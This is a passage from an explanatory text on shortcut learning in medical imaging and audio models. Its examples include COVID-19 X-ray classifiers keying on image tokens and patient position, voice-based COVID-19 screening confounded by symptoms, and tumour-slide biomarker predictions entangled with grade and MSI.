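DeGrave and colleagues did the most thorough investigation. They built one dataset in the usual way and another with both classes from one region of Spain, expecting the second to be safer.

| | Negative images | Positive images |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from 30,805 patients at one American hospital (ChestX-ray14) | 408 from 262 patients in various countries (GitHub) |
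| Dataset II | 96,270 from 63,939 patients at one hospital in the Valencia region (PadChest) | 1,596 from 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the same region (BIMCV-COVID-19+) |

The team's main network had the same design as CheXNet and several published COVID-19 models. Papers usually described how to train a model but didn't provide the trained model, and training runs differ slightly by chance. The team therefore trained and audited hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

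Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on unseen images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Pedrosa and colleagues quote AUCs of 0.992 and 0.76, respectively. The loss is about half if measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, since the networks' advantage over guessing fell from 0.492 to 0.26.

Training on Dataset II and testing on Dataset I also produced high internal and low external scores. Drawing both classes from the same region had not removed the confounding, because they still came from separate repositories. The negatives came from PadChest, whose images were taken at a single hospital, and Pedrosa and colleagues date the ones they used to between 2009 and 2017. The positives came from 11 hospitals between February and April 2020. A network could still separate the classes by the hospital's equipment or the age of the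 image. The experiment did not test a dataset in which every hospital supplies both classes.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked other explanations for the drop, including that the DenseNet was too complex, since earlier research had suggested that larger models are more prone to learning spurious cues. The simpler AlexNet did not generalise any better, nor did a network that predicted only COVID-19 instead of COVID-19 and 14 other findings.

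The team also tried a logistic regression. They passed each X-ray through a DenseNet trained only on everyday photographs, took the 1,024 numbers from its second-to-last layer, and fitted one weight to each. The DenseNet stayed fixed, so only the regression was trained on X-rays. The gap between internal and external performance was no smaller than before.

A simple final layer therefore doesn't protect against shortcuts if its inputs already reveal the source. This regression has the same form as an interpretable baseline, but a doctor can't dispute its weight on the 611th output of a network the way they could dispute a weight of 0.7 on smoking. DeGrave and colleagues note that the earlier research on larger models used a different training method, which gives some cases extra weight, so this result doesn't refute that research.

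The remaining alternative was that the networks had learned real signs of COVID-19, but the label meant something different in each dataset. Medical papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look normal. The team relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap persisted, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

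### Finding the cues

To see what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues first drew saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction. Their method compares an X-ray $x$ with many reference images $x'$, here COVID-19-negative images from the training data. It blends each reference gradually into the X-ray and tracks how the network's output $f$ responds to each pixel along the way. The credit for pixel $i$ is

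$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the blend has progressed. Suppose a pixel inside a letter L has a brightness of 200 in the X-ray and 50 in the reference. If each extra unit of brightness there raises the output by 0.002 on average, the pixel gets a credit of 150 × 0.002, or 0.3.

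The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality tokens, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the GitHub images. They highlighted the bottom corners most strongly in one positive X-ray and only the diaphragm in another. Radiologists don't routinely use the diaphragm, the heart's outline or the image's edges to look for COVID-19. These regions probably reflected how staff had positioned the patients and taken the images.

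A saliency map shows where an important feature is but not what it is, so the team also trained networks to alter the images. One network turned negative X-rays into ones that looked like the positive collection, and another did the reverse. Each was trained against a network that learned to distinguish its output from real images. To discourage unnecessary changes, the training also required an image altered in one direction and then back to match the original.

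These networks increased or decreased the opacity of both lungs, as a radiologist would expect when COVID-19 appears or disappears. But they also frequently added or removed tokens and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. The alterations therefore included most of what the classifiers relied on, although this test couldn't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the tokens.

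### Swapping the tokens

To isolate the effect of the laterality tokens, the team swapped them by hand between one positive and one negative X-ray and measured how each prediction changed. Because pasting anything into an X-ray might affect a network's prediction, they repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size.

With the token from the positive image, the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into roughly even odds. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. The published p-values imply that only four of the 1,000 random patches raised the negative image's score by more, and that none lowered the positive image's score as much.

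They tested patient position in a similar way. Shoulders tended to appear at the upper border in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray into its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

These figures show that the networks responded to the tokens and positions themselves, which neither the saliency maps nor the drop in AUC could prove. The figures come from individual images, so they don't give the average effect of a token or a shoulder.

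### Passing an external test for the wrong reason

An external test can expose a network that relies on text markers in the images, but some shortcuts, such as chest drains, also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and both predictions remained accurate on images from other sources. A COVID-19 network could use either cue in any dataset where the cue is correlated with infection. The COVID-19 networks did use differences in patient position, which were present in both datasets.

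The beam's direction shows how large the effect could be. Staff often X-ray very ill patients from front to back instead of back to front, because those patients can't easily move. Suppose 70% of COVID-19 patients and 20% of other patients are X-rayed from front to back. A model that detects only the direction would have an AUC of 0.75 at every hospital with those proportions, almost the same as the 0.76 in the external test.

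DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because about half of it disappeared at new hospitals and shortcuts that carried over could account for part of the rest. They didn't measure how large that part was, so "a minority" is an inference. The networks may still have learned something about lungs, since the saliency maps sometimes highlighted them and the image-altering networks found plausible signs of disease there.

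### How much an X-ray can show

Shortcuts may not explain all of the drop in performance at new hospitals. Pedrosa and colleagues trained a network on 284,793 images pooled from public collections and tested it on 6,361 from a hospital in Portugal. The Portuguese set included everyone who had both an X-ray and a PCR test there between March and July 2020. Across training runs, the network's AUC was about 0.99 or higher on the pooled data and between 0.55 and 0.63 on the Portuguese set.

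Two radiologists also did worst on the Portuguese images. Many of those patients were probably in the early stages of the disease, when an X-ray shows little, whereas the public images came mostly from severe cases. After the team retrained the network on the radiologists' readings, its AUC was only 0.56 to 0.59 on images from the hospital's emergency department machine, compared with 0.68 to 0.86 on images from the three machines that served the wards and intensive care.

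The networks had a large advantage over the two radiologists where an image's source revealed its diagnosis. They clearly outperformed the radiologists on the pooled data and on a Spanish dataset whose positives and negatives came from different hospitals and years, provided that they had trained on images from the same dataset. On datasets they had not trained on, they typically matched the radiologists or did worse.

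Retraining on the radiologists' readings weakened the link between an image's source and its label. Infected patients whose lungs looked clear now counted as normal, so the COVID-19 collections supplied examples of both classes. The AUC fell to between 0.90 and 0.97 on the pooled data but rose to between 0.61 and 0.70 on the data from Portugal.

### Contrast and sharpness

Without tokens, arrows and borders, X-rays would still differ in contrast and sharpness inside the lungs, and radiologists need both to see disease. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) devised a way to look for these cues before training a diagnostic model.

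The team took 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital, randomly split them in half, and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. They then trained networks, which they call shortcut detectives, to tell the halves apart. Because none of the images had a recorded disease, the networks could learn only the planted difference.

Each detective had to pass two checks on X-rays from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals in the same months. The first check used the original images, on which a detective should be unable to separate the classes, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. For the second, the team altered the contrast or sharpness of the images in one class, and the detectives separated the classes perfectly.

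The team then applied the detectives to COVIDx, the public dataset that COVID-Net's developers had released, and to three others. The sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 on COVIDx and the contrast detective 0.81, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On the other three datasets, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Finally, they trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and one on the Henry Ford images:

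| Trained on | Internal test | Wisconsin | Spain | American multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the perfect internal score did much worse than the other model everywhere else. The detectives measure only contrast and sharpness, so those two cues can't fully explain the collapse. Tokens or other differences between the sources probably contributed. The Henry Ford results show what is possible with a better dataset. An Italian team had reported a similar AUC of 0.80 in 2020 with a dataset it had collected itself, when others were reporting near-perfect results from models trained on pooled data.

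### What became of the models

A 2021 systematic review covered models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. The reviewers found 2,212 studies in a search up to 3 October 2020. They kept 320 after reading the full texts, and 62 of these documented their methods well enough for detailed review. The reviewers concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

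Of the 62 studies reviewed, 55 had a high risk of bias, and it could not be ruled out in the other seven. Forty-eight had only an internal test. Sixteen used X-rays of young children as a comparison group, often without mentioning the patients' ages. One study's "external" test set contained the collections used to train its model. Source-label confounding was only part of the problem, since about half of the studies used private data, and many had too few patients or left out important details. These findings concern the published evidence and don't prove that every model was worthless.

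Few of the models seem to have affected patients. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where DeGrave's team worked, reported that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". Doctors mostly relied on PCR tests, and hospitals worried about liability.

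Newer datasets show that the flaw is avoidable. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each hospital should contribute both positives and negatives, and that improving the data had helped far more than changing the network's design. The Henry Ford dataset follows this rule, as does the Wisconsin dataset, which takes consecutive patients from a single health system. The Spanish collection in Zhang and colleagues' study also improves on the one DeGrave's team used, because its positives and negatives came from the same 11 hospitals and the same months.

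This design prevents a model from inferring the diagnosis from the source, but sicker patients may still get different kinds of X-ray within each hospital. The Henry Ford model's steady score of 0.75 to 0.79 is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one hospital's equipment. It is weaker evidence that the model relies only on the lungs, because a model that uses the beam's direction can also pass an external test.

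Researchers also continued to assemble data the older way. *Detection of COVID-19 in X-ray Images*, published in December 2022, took its positives from a collection of images from articles, websites and other public datasets. COVIDx was still available for download that month.

If developers use generated X-rays to make up for a shortage of images from sick patients, a network could learn to detect the generator instead of the disease. Zhang and colleagues tested their detectors on 943 normal chest X-rays produced by an image generator and 1,000 real ones from the archive used to train it. The generated images looked convincing, but the contrast detector could tell them from the real ones in 95% of pairs.

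## Extra accuracy that recorded facts already supply

Some cues that networks use are medically relevant but already available from other sources. A patient can say whether they have a cough, and a pathologist records a tumour's grade. If a network infers the same fact from a recording or a slide, and the baseline leaves that fact out, the network will seem to provide new information.

### COVID-19 in a voice

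During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs and voices, which could have let any smartphone serve as a test. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 papers with encouraging results by July 2022. In 44 of them, the AUC or a similar score was above 0.90.

The team then ran a much larger study as part of the British government's pandemic response. Between March 2021 and March 2022, 67,842 adults recorded themselves reading a sentence aloud, breathing out sharply, and coughing. All had a PCR result, and 23,514 were infected. The team fixed its analysis plan in advance, including the composition of each training and test set, so it couldn't pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

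The best of the three models was a transformer pretrained on more than two million other audio clips. It did better on the spoken sentence than on the coughs. The table gives its AUCs for the sentence.

| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.846 |
| Selected regions, ethnic groups and first languages kept out of training | 0.800 |
| People who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.818 |
| Matched | 0.619 |
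| Matched, joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.621 |

The first matched set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. The two groups had equal numbers of people with each combination of age band, sex, recruitment route and six yes-or-no health items, such as cough, sore throat and having any symptom. As in the hip fracture study, matching removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

Testing on people from new places and later dates did not expose the problem, because the study had recruited them in the same way as everyone else. Training on people matched so that their recorded symptoms were no help did not produce a much better model. Its AUC on the matched test set was 0.635, though it was trained on only about a fifth as many people.

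### How recruitment ties symptoms to infection

Volunteers came from two programmes. NHS Test and Trace mostly tested people who had reported symptoms. REACT, a national survey, tested a random sample of the population and supplied a higher proportion of uninfected volunteers.

Suppose a study with this mixture takes 1,000 infected people from test centres, 960 of whom have symptoms. Of its 1,000 uninfected people, 100 come from test centres and all have symptoms, while 900 come from a random survey and 180 of them have symptoms, perhaps from colds. Symptoms are present in 96% of the infected group and 28% of the uninfected group. The study has missed most infected people without symptoms, because they had no reason to visit a test centre.

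The real figures were close to these. Coppock and colleagues compared them with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected. The last column gives the AUC from asking only whether the person has any symptoms.

| | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | Correlation | AUC of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study's recruits | 96% | 27% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
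| General population | 65% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Matched test set | 93% | 93% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Among the recruits, one yes-or-no question was therefore as accurate as the transformer, which scored 0.846. Against that baseline, the residual is about zero.

The drop between the two correlations exaggerates the effect of recruitment, because a correlation also shrinks when one of the two traits is rare. If 35% of the general population were infected, as in the study, and symptoms were as common in each group as before, the correlation would be about 0.45. Recruitment explains the drop from 0.66 to 0.45, and the rarity of infection explains the rest. The AUC doesn't depend on how common the infection is, so its drop from 0.85 to 0.73 is a better measure of recruitment's effect.

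Recruitment can also create correlations that have no medical basis. If older people were more willing to join a survey than to visit a test centre, the uninfected volunteers would be older on average, and a network could use how old a voice sounds to predict infection. That cue would fail in any population recruited differently.

A plot of the transformer's internal representations supports the explanation based on symptoms. In an unmatched test set, people with and without COVID-19 formed separate clusters, but so did people with and without a cough. In the matched set, only the clusters for cough remained.

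### What a recording adds to a questionnaire

A matched test shows what the model relied on, but a health service would want to know whether recordings improve on asking people about their symptoms. To find out, Coppock and colleagues drew a test set from their volunteers that resembled the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people. Although the interpretable baseline was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it was close to a symptom checklist. Its inputs were symptoms, respiratory conditions, age, sex, smoking and ethnicity.

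The symptoms model had an AUC of 0.757 and the audio model 0.733, so the residual was negative. The audio model was barely better than the single question about symptoms, which has an AUC of about 0.73 in such a population. A model that used both the recording and the questionnaire had an AUC of 0.787.

Another team's public dataset gave a similar result. Predictions from symptoms scored 0.81, the transformer 0.68 and that team's own network 0.66. The dataset had a milder form of the same imbalance, with symptoms in 84% of infected people and 49% of uninfected people. The test set had only 200 people.

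The value of an extra 0.03 depends on the cost of mistakes. The team measured a test's benefit in infections prevented. In the simplest version of their formula, the benefit per person tested is

$$\pi\,(R-\varepsilon)\,s \;-\; (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon\,(1-c)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people infected, $R$ is how many others each of them would infect, $\varepsilon$ is the harm of isolating one person, $s$ is the share of infected people the test catches, and $c$ is the share of uninfected people it clears. Suppose 2% are infected, each would infect one other person, and isolating someone does as much harm as 0.02 infections. The question about symptoms catches 65% and clears 80%, so asking 1,000 people is worth about nine prevented infections. If isolation does ten times as much harm, the same question has a value of about −29, which is worse than testing nobody.

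When the team chose the best cut-off for each model, symptoms alone did better under some conditions and symptoms plus audio did better under others. The title's phrase "no evidence" of improved screening fits this result better than it fits the AUCs, where adding audio gave a small but highly significant improvement. Audio might still be useful where nobody can ask about symptoms or where people have a reason to lie about them.

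### The remaining 0.03

The gain from 0.757 to 0.787 is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the p-value was about one in ten billion. It may be because COVID-19 changes the voice in a way that people can't report. The matched AUC of 0.62 could be a sign of this. It was fairly uniform, with a confidence interval that included 0.62 in 84 of the 88 largest matched groups.

A weak baseline could also produce the gain. The questionnaire noted only whether someone had a cough, whereas a recording also contains information about how hoarse or breathless they are. The symptoms model had no inputs for fever or loss of smell, though the other team's dataset recorded both. The researchers also left the random forest at its default settings. A longer questionnaire and a better-tuned model might close some of the gap.

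Unrecorded differences between the volunteers are another possible explanation. For example, infected people may have recorded themselves in different rooms or had symptoms they didn't report. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences in two ways.

They trained a deliberately weak model, which received only 14 summary numbers per recording and was poor at telling coughs from laughter. They reasoned that such a model couldn't detect a subtle sign of COVID-19, so any matched case it got right probably contained a cruder cue. After they removed those cases, the transformer's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on infected and uninfected people, fell from 0.59 to 0.51. Removing cases that one model classifies correctly tends to lower another model's score too, so the drop is weak evidence that the cue was a confounder.

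The second test replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. If a model had relied on something only COVID-19 produces, its AUC should have fallen to 0.50. A simpler model, which had scored 0.60 on the matched set, still scored 0.55, so part of what it used must also be present in uninfected people's recordings. That could be background noise or the effect of a sore throat, since the closest match for a voice made hoarse by COVID-19 may be one made hoarse by a cold. The team considers the results inconclusive. A real vocal sign of COVID-19 could still exist, but it would have to be weak.

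### Tumour grade as a baseline

Cancer researchers have made a similar comparison with tumour slides. They train networks to predict biomarkers, such as mutations and hormone receptors, that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally need separate tests to find these biomarkers, but nearly every patient already has a stained slide. The pathologist examining that slide also records the tumour's grade, a rating of how abnormal it looks.

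Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, analysed 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They found that biomarkers are strongly linked to one another and to grade, and that networks learn the combination instead of isolating the target biomarker. They call the gain over routine features such as grade "modest" for several biomarkers. The University of Warwick's press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, reports just over 80% for the networks and about 75% for grade alone on certain tasks, but does not name the biomarkers.

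On those figures, a single rating that the hospital already has accounts for all but about five points of the model's accuracy. Co-author Kim Branson, of the drug company GSK, says in the release that a model that provides no information beyond grade has "just automated a shortcut".

If networks rely on grade, they should do worse among tumours of the same grade. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments on the study and the team's replies, gives AUCs for several such tests. TP53 is a gene that is often mutated in cancer, and the oestrogen receptor determines whether a breast tumour is likely to respond to hormone treatment.

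| Prediction | All grades | Within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| TP53 mutation, breast cancer | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer (white patients) | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer, outside data | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

For the breast cancer tests, the team trained a new model within each grade, so part of the drop may come from having fewer patients to learn from. Grade can't explain all of the models' accuracy, because the new models still scored well above 0.5. They had learned something about the biomarker, or about other features linked to it, that isn't recorded in the grade.

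After one reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the models tested, the team added TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports, and found the same pattern. Another reviewer suspected differences between patient populations. Ancestry is an unlikely explanation, because the drops persisted when the team restricted the breast cancer analysis to 717 white patients.

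The most striking result in the replies is harder to interpret. A model for TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer had an AUC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in the archive it was trained on, but 0.36 among high-grade tumours from another collection. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between grade and the mutation in the second collection. But all the tumours in this comparison were high-grade, so grade itself can't explain the drop. Other features linked to the mutation may have differed between the collections, or the sample may have been too small for a stable estimate.

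### BRAF and microsatellite instability

The best-understood example comes from bowel cancer. In the slide study by Howard and colleagues, predictions of BRAF mutations still worked when no hospital supplied both training and test slides, so they don't depend only on a laboratory's stain. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* reported "clinical-grade performance" for BRAF on a large external group of patients.

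Popa, Șiancu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, explain why such a model may not be detecting the mutation itself in BRAF, a gene that helps control cell growth. In many bowel tumours, a BRAF mutation comes with widespread chemical tagging of the DNA, which switches genes off. If the tagging silences MLH1, a gene the cell needs to repair copying errors, errors build up in short repeated stretches of DNA called microsatellites. Tumours with this microsatellite instability (MSI) often attract many immune cells and produce pools of mucus, both easy to see on a slide.

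The visible features are therefore linked to the BRAF mutation only indirectly, and either can occur without the other. People with Lynch syndrome inherit a faulty repair gene, so their tumours can have MSI without a BRAF mutation. Other tumours have the mutation but keep MLH1 working and never develop MSI. A model that relies on immune cells and mucus will tend to predict a BRAF mutation wrongly in the first group and miss it in the second.

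Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have MSI, and 45 of them also have a BRAF mutation. That is 30%, about the share that Popa and colleagues give for cases that are not inherited. Another 60 patients have the mutation without MSI. A model that detects only MSI would catch 45 of the 105 mutations and wrongly flag 105 of the other 895 patients, for an AUC of 0.66. If 60% of the patients with MSI had the mutation instead, the same model's AUC would be 0.76. The increase would come entirely from the change in patients. Among patients who all have MSI, or all lack it, the model's AUC would be 0.5.

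Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, tested this in 1,912 patients. Their network predicted many alterations at once, and in the main external test its AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF mutation. Its BRAF scores tended to follow its MSI scores and were often wrong for patients who had only one of the two. Among patients without MSI, the network's AUCs for mutations were only about 0.60 to 0.70.

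The team also trained a version without MSI labels, and its BRAF results barely changed. In one group of patients, the AUC was 0.82 instead of 0.83. The network could still learn MSI's appearance without the label, because that appearance helped it predict BRAF.

The network may also have learned a little about BRAF. Pathologists who reviewed the regions it weighted most heavily noticed small clusters of cancer cells breaking away from the tumour's edge, particularly in BRAF-mutated tumours without MSI. These clusters could be a more direct sign of the mutation, but the main test included only 39 such tumours.

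### Is correlated biology a shortcut?

There is a good case that using the link between BRAF and MSI isn't a shortcut. The link arises inside the tumour, so it doesn't disappear when a hospital buys a new scanner. Gustav and colleagues describe the appearance of MSI as "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning that several linked alterations jointly produce the appearance the pathologist sees. Doctors routinely reason from such links. It would also be unreasonable to expect a model to detect a mutation without using any of its consequences, since a stained slide doesn't show the DNA sequence.

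The opposing case starts with patients who have one feature without the other. A model that has learned only the link is systematically wrong for these patients, and its overall AUC obscures the errors because they are a minority. The strength of the link also varies between groups of patients, even when the biology is the same. According to Popa and colleagues, MSI occurs in up to 20% of stage II bowel cancers but only about 4% to 5% of those that have spread. A model that learned to recognise BRAF mutations by the signs of MSI would find those signs in a much smaller share of advanced cancers.

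Both arguments are partly right. Under the definition based on whether a cue still adds information in use, the appearance of MSI is usually legitimate evidence about BRAF when nobody has tested the tumour for MSI. Once the hospital has an MSI result, its appearance adds little, and a doctor who treats the BRAF score as independent evidence will count MSI twice.

Distinguishing BRAF from MSI matters most for choosing drugs. MSI predicts a response to immunotherapy, whereas doctors treat BRAF-mutated tumours with drugs that block the mutated protein and a related growth signal. A model that confuses the two could lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment. A reviewer for Nature Biomedical Engineering asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction when a standard laboratory test is available. The team agreed that current models should not replace such tests.

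Relying on immune cells and mucus matters much less when the goal is to find MSI itself, because they are consequences of MSI. Popa and colleagues describe Deepath-MSI, which caught 94.6% of MSI cases in a real-world group and correctly ruled out MSI in 90.7% of the other patients. Its published error rates imply that about 5% of the group had MSI. Out of 1,000 such patients, it would send about 135 for laboratory testing, 47 of whom would have MSI, and miss about three MSI cases. Using the same approach to decide who gets a BRAF test would be riskier, because it would miss many patients who have the mutation but not MSI.

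A drug company can use the correlation between BRAF mutations and MSI to search an archive for tumours likely to carry the mutation, as long as a laboratory confirms each case. But the correlation can mislead a scientist who wants to learn what the mutation does to tissue. A heatmap of the model's BRAF predictions would highlight immune cells, and the scientist might report them as a new effect of the mutation, although pathologists have long known them as a sign of MSI.

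Even a model's developers can find it difficult to tell old knowledge from new. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* concludes that its models had mainly learned already known links between tissue features and biomarkers. It also warns that people who inspect a model's features tend to see and describe the ones they already know, so they could miss a new one.

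## Signals that people had not named and that held up

Some networks have predicted things that experts did not know an image could show. The Adelaide hip fracture model seems to rely on signs that radiologists already check, so it isn't one of them. Stronger candidates for an unnamed signal come from photographs of the eye, X-rays of the chest and knee, mammograms, and chess. In some of these cases, researchers have since worked out part of what the network had learned and taught it to people.

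### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photograph shows blood vessels, the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the small pit that gives the sharpest vision). Eye doctors can't normally tell the patient's sex from it.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on retinal photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a British research study, and EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 both on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and on 999 from EyePACS.

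A scanner shortcut is unlikely, because UK Biobank used one model of camera for everyone. But both sources of test images had also supplied training images, so these were internal tests. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then reported an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on UK Biobank. Accuracy was 78.6% on an external test, so their network kept most of its advantage over guessing. It did worse on eyes with disease at the fovea, which suggests that part of the signal is in the fovea.

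Poplin and colleagues also tried to predict heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events within five years. Their network reached an AUC of 0.70 from the photograph alone, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Age and blood pressure each reached 0.66 on their own. The test set had only 150 events, so all these figures are imprecise. The network could estimate a patient's age to within 3.3 years on average, so it may have predicted these events largely by reading known risk factors from the eye. The result for sex is much stronger evidence of an unnamed signal, although clinics have little use for it because they already know the patient's sex.

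### Naming the difference and teaching it

Heatmaps gave the first clue to how the network predicted sex. They highlighted the optic disc in 78% of images and the vessels in 71%, but a heatmap can't show how the disc differs between men and women.

*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* recounts a study that started from features eye doctors already measure. The researchers photographed the eyes of 112 healthy volunteers and recorded the colour around the optic disc, the disc's shape and the angles of the vessels. A logistic regression on these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779. Women's optic discs were more oval, for example, and one of their main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

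In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues objected that the group had tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about two would be expected to pass by chance. There was also no evidence that the networks used the same features.

Delavari and colleagues started from a network instead. They trained it on healthy eyes only, so that it couldn't exploit diseases that are more common in one sex. They then used it to alter photographs until they looked more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like lines and a more prominent disc. From these pictures, the team wrote down 14 specific hypotheses and tested them on 100 new photographs, where nine held. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held again:

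| Measurement | Men | Women | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching points in the vessels | 349 | 333 | 0.30 |
| Number of vessel branches | 351 | 335 | 0.27 |
| Brightness around the disc | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.24 |
| Total vessel length (pixels) | 11,381 | 11,148 | 0.21 |
| Vessel cover, upper quarter near the temple | 14.2% | 13.9% | 0.19 |

The effect size, $d$, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within each sex. All five are small. If the features were independent and followed bell curves, their combined effect size and AUC would be

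$$d_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d_{\text{total}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The five effect sizes combine to 0.55, for an AUC of 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, because four of the five describe the same blood vessels.

The team then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise. Each participant saw a man's retina next to a woman's and had to pick the man's, so their scores are on the same scale as an AUC. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right before the training, no better than guessing, and 65.9% after about 15 minutes of explanation and practice. The non-experts improved from 52.0% to 66.2%. The scores after training were close to the network's own AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets.

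The training included 50 practice pairs with the correct answers, and no group practised without hearing the explanation. The participants may have picked up other cues from the practice, which would help explain why they did slightly better than the five features should allow.

Researchers have therefore named part of the signal. The network in this study learned from only a few thousand photographs, and its features may cover little of what the network with an AUC of 0.97 used.

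In 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* applied the approach to people whose diabetes had damaged their retinas. Its network predicted sex at least as well as earlier networks trained on similarly small collections, despite having fewer training images. The paper suggests that the disease may look different in men and women. That conclusion depends on the disease being equally advanced in both, since a network could otherwise predict sex from its severity.

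### Race from an X-ray

Radiologists don't know of any way to tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks can. In the final version, published in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author, networks predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, and performance stayed high at hospitals that had not supplied training data.

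The team tested several explanations a doctor might suggest. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The patients' recorded diseases reached 0.61, as did breast density in mammograms. The signal was not confined to one part of the body or one level of detail, and networks could still predict race from X-rays filtered so heavily that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

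A signal spread so widely through an image could come from the body or from the equipment. The traces of a hospital in the 2018 pneumonia study were similarly widespread. In 2024, William Lotter found that in two large chest X-ray collections, the settings used to take and process the images influenced networks' predictions of race. The settings partly reflected how hospitals had imaged different groups of patients. Networks' ability to predict race is well established, but researchers still dispute how much of it comes from anatomy, and nobody has named an anatomical feature that accounts for it.

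Whatever its source, the signal can serve as a shortcut to a diagnosis. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on correcting shortcuts in chest X-ray models, explains that networks can estimate age, sex and body size from an image, which biases their predictions when a disease is more common in one group. An enlarged heart is more common in older people, for example, so a network can improve its score by detecting age. Race can work the same way. A signal that people had not named can therefore hold up without being a sign of the disease itself, and anyone claiming to have found a new sign has to rule out this kind of shortcut.

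### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

A 2021 study of knee pain faced this problem. Doctors use X-rays to grade osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. The grade is only loosely related to how much the knee hurts. Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, had suggested that analyses might be leaving out the features that best distinguish painful knees.

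Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Alternatively, the grade, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may miss damage inside the knee.

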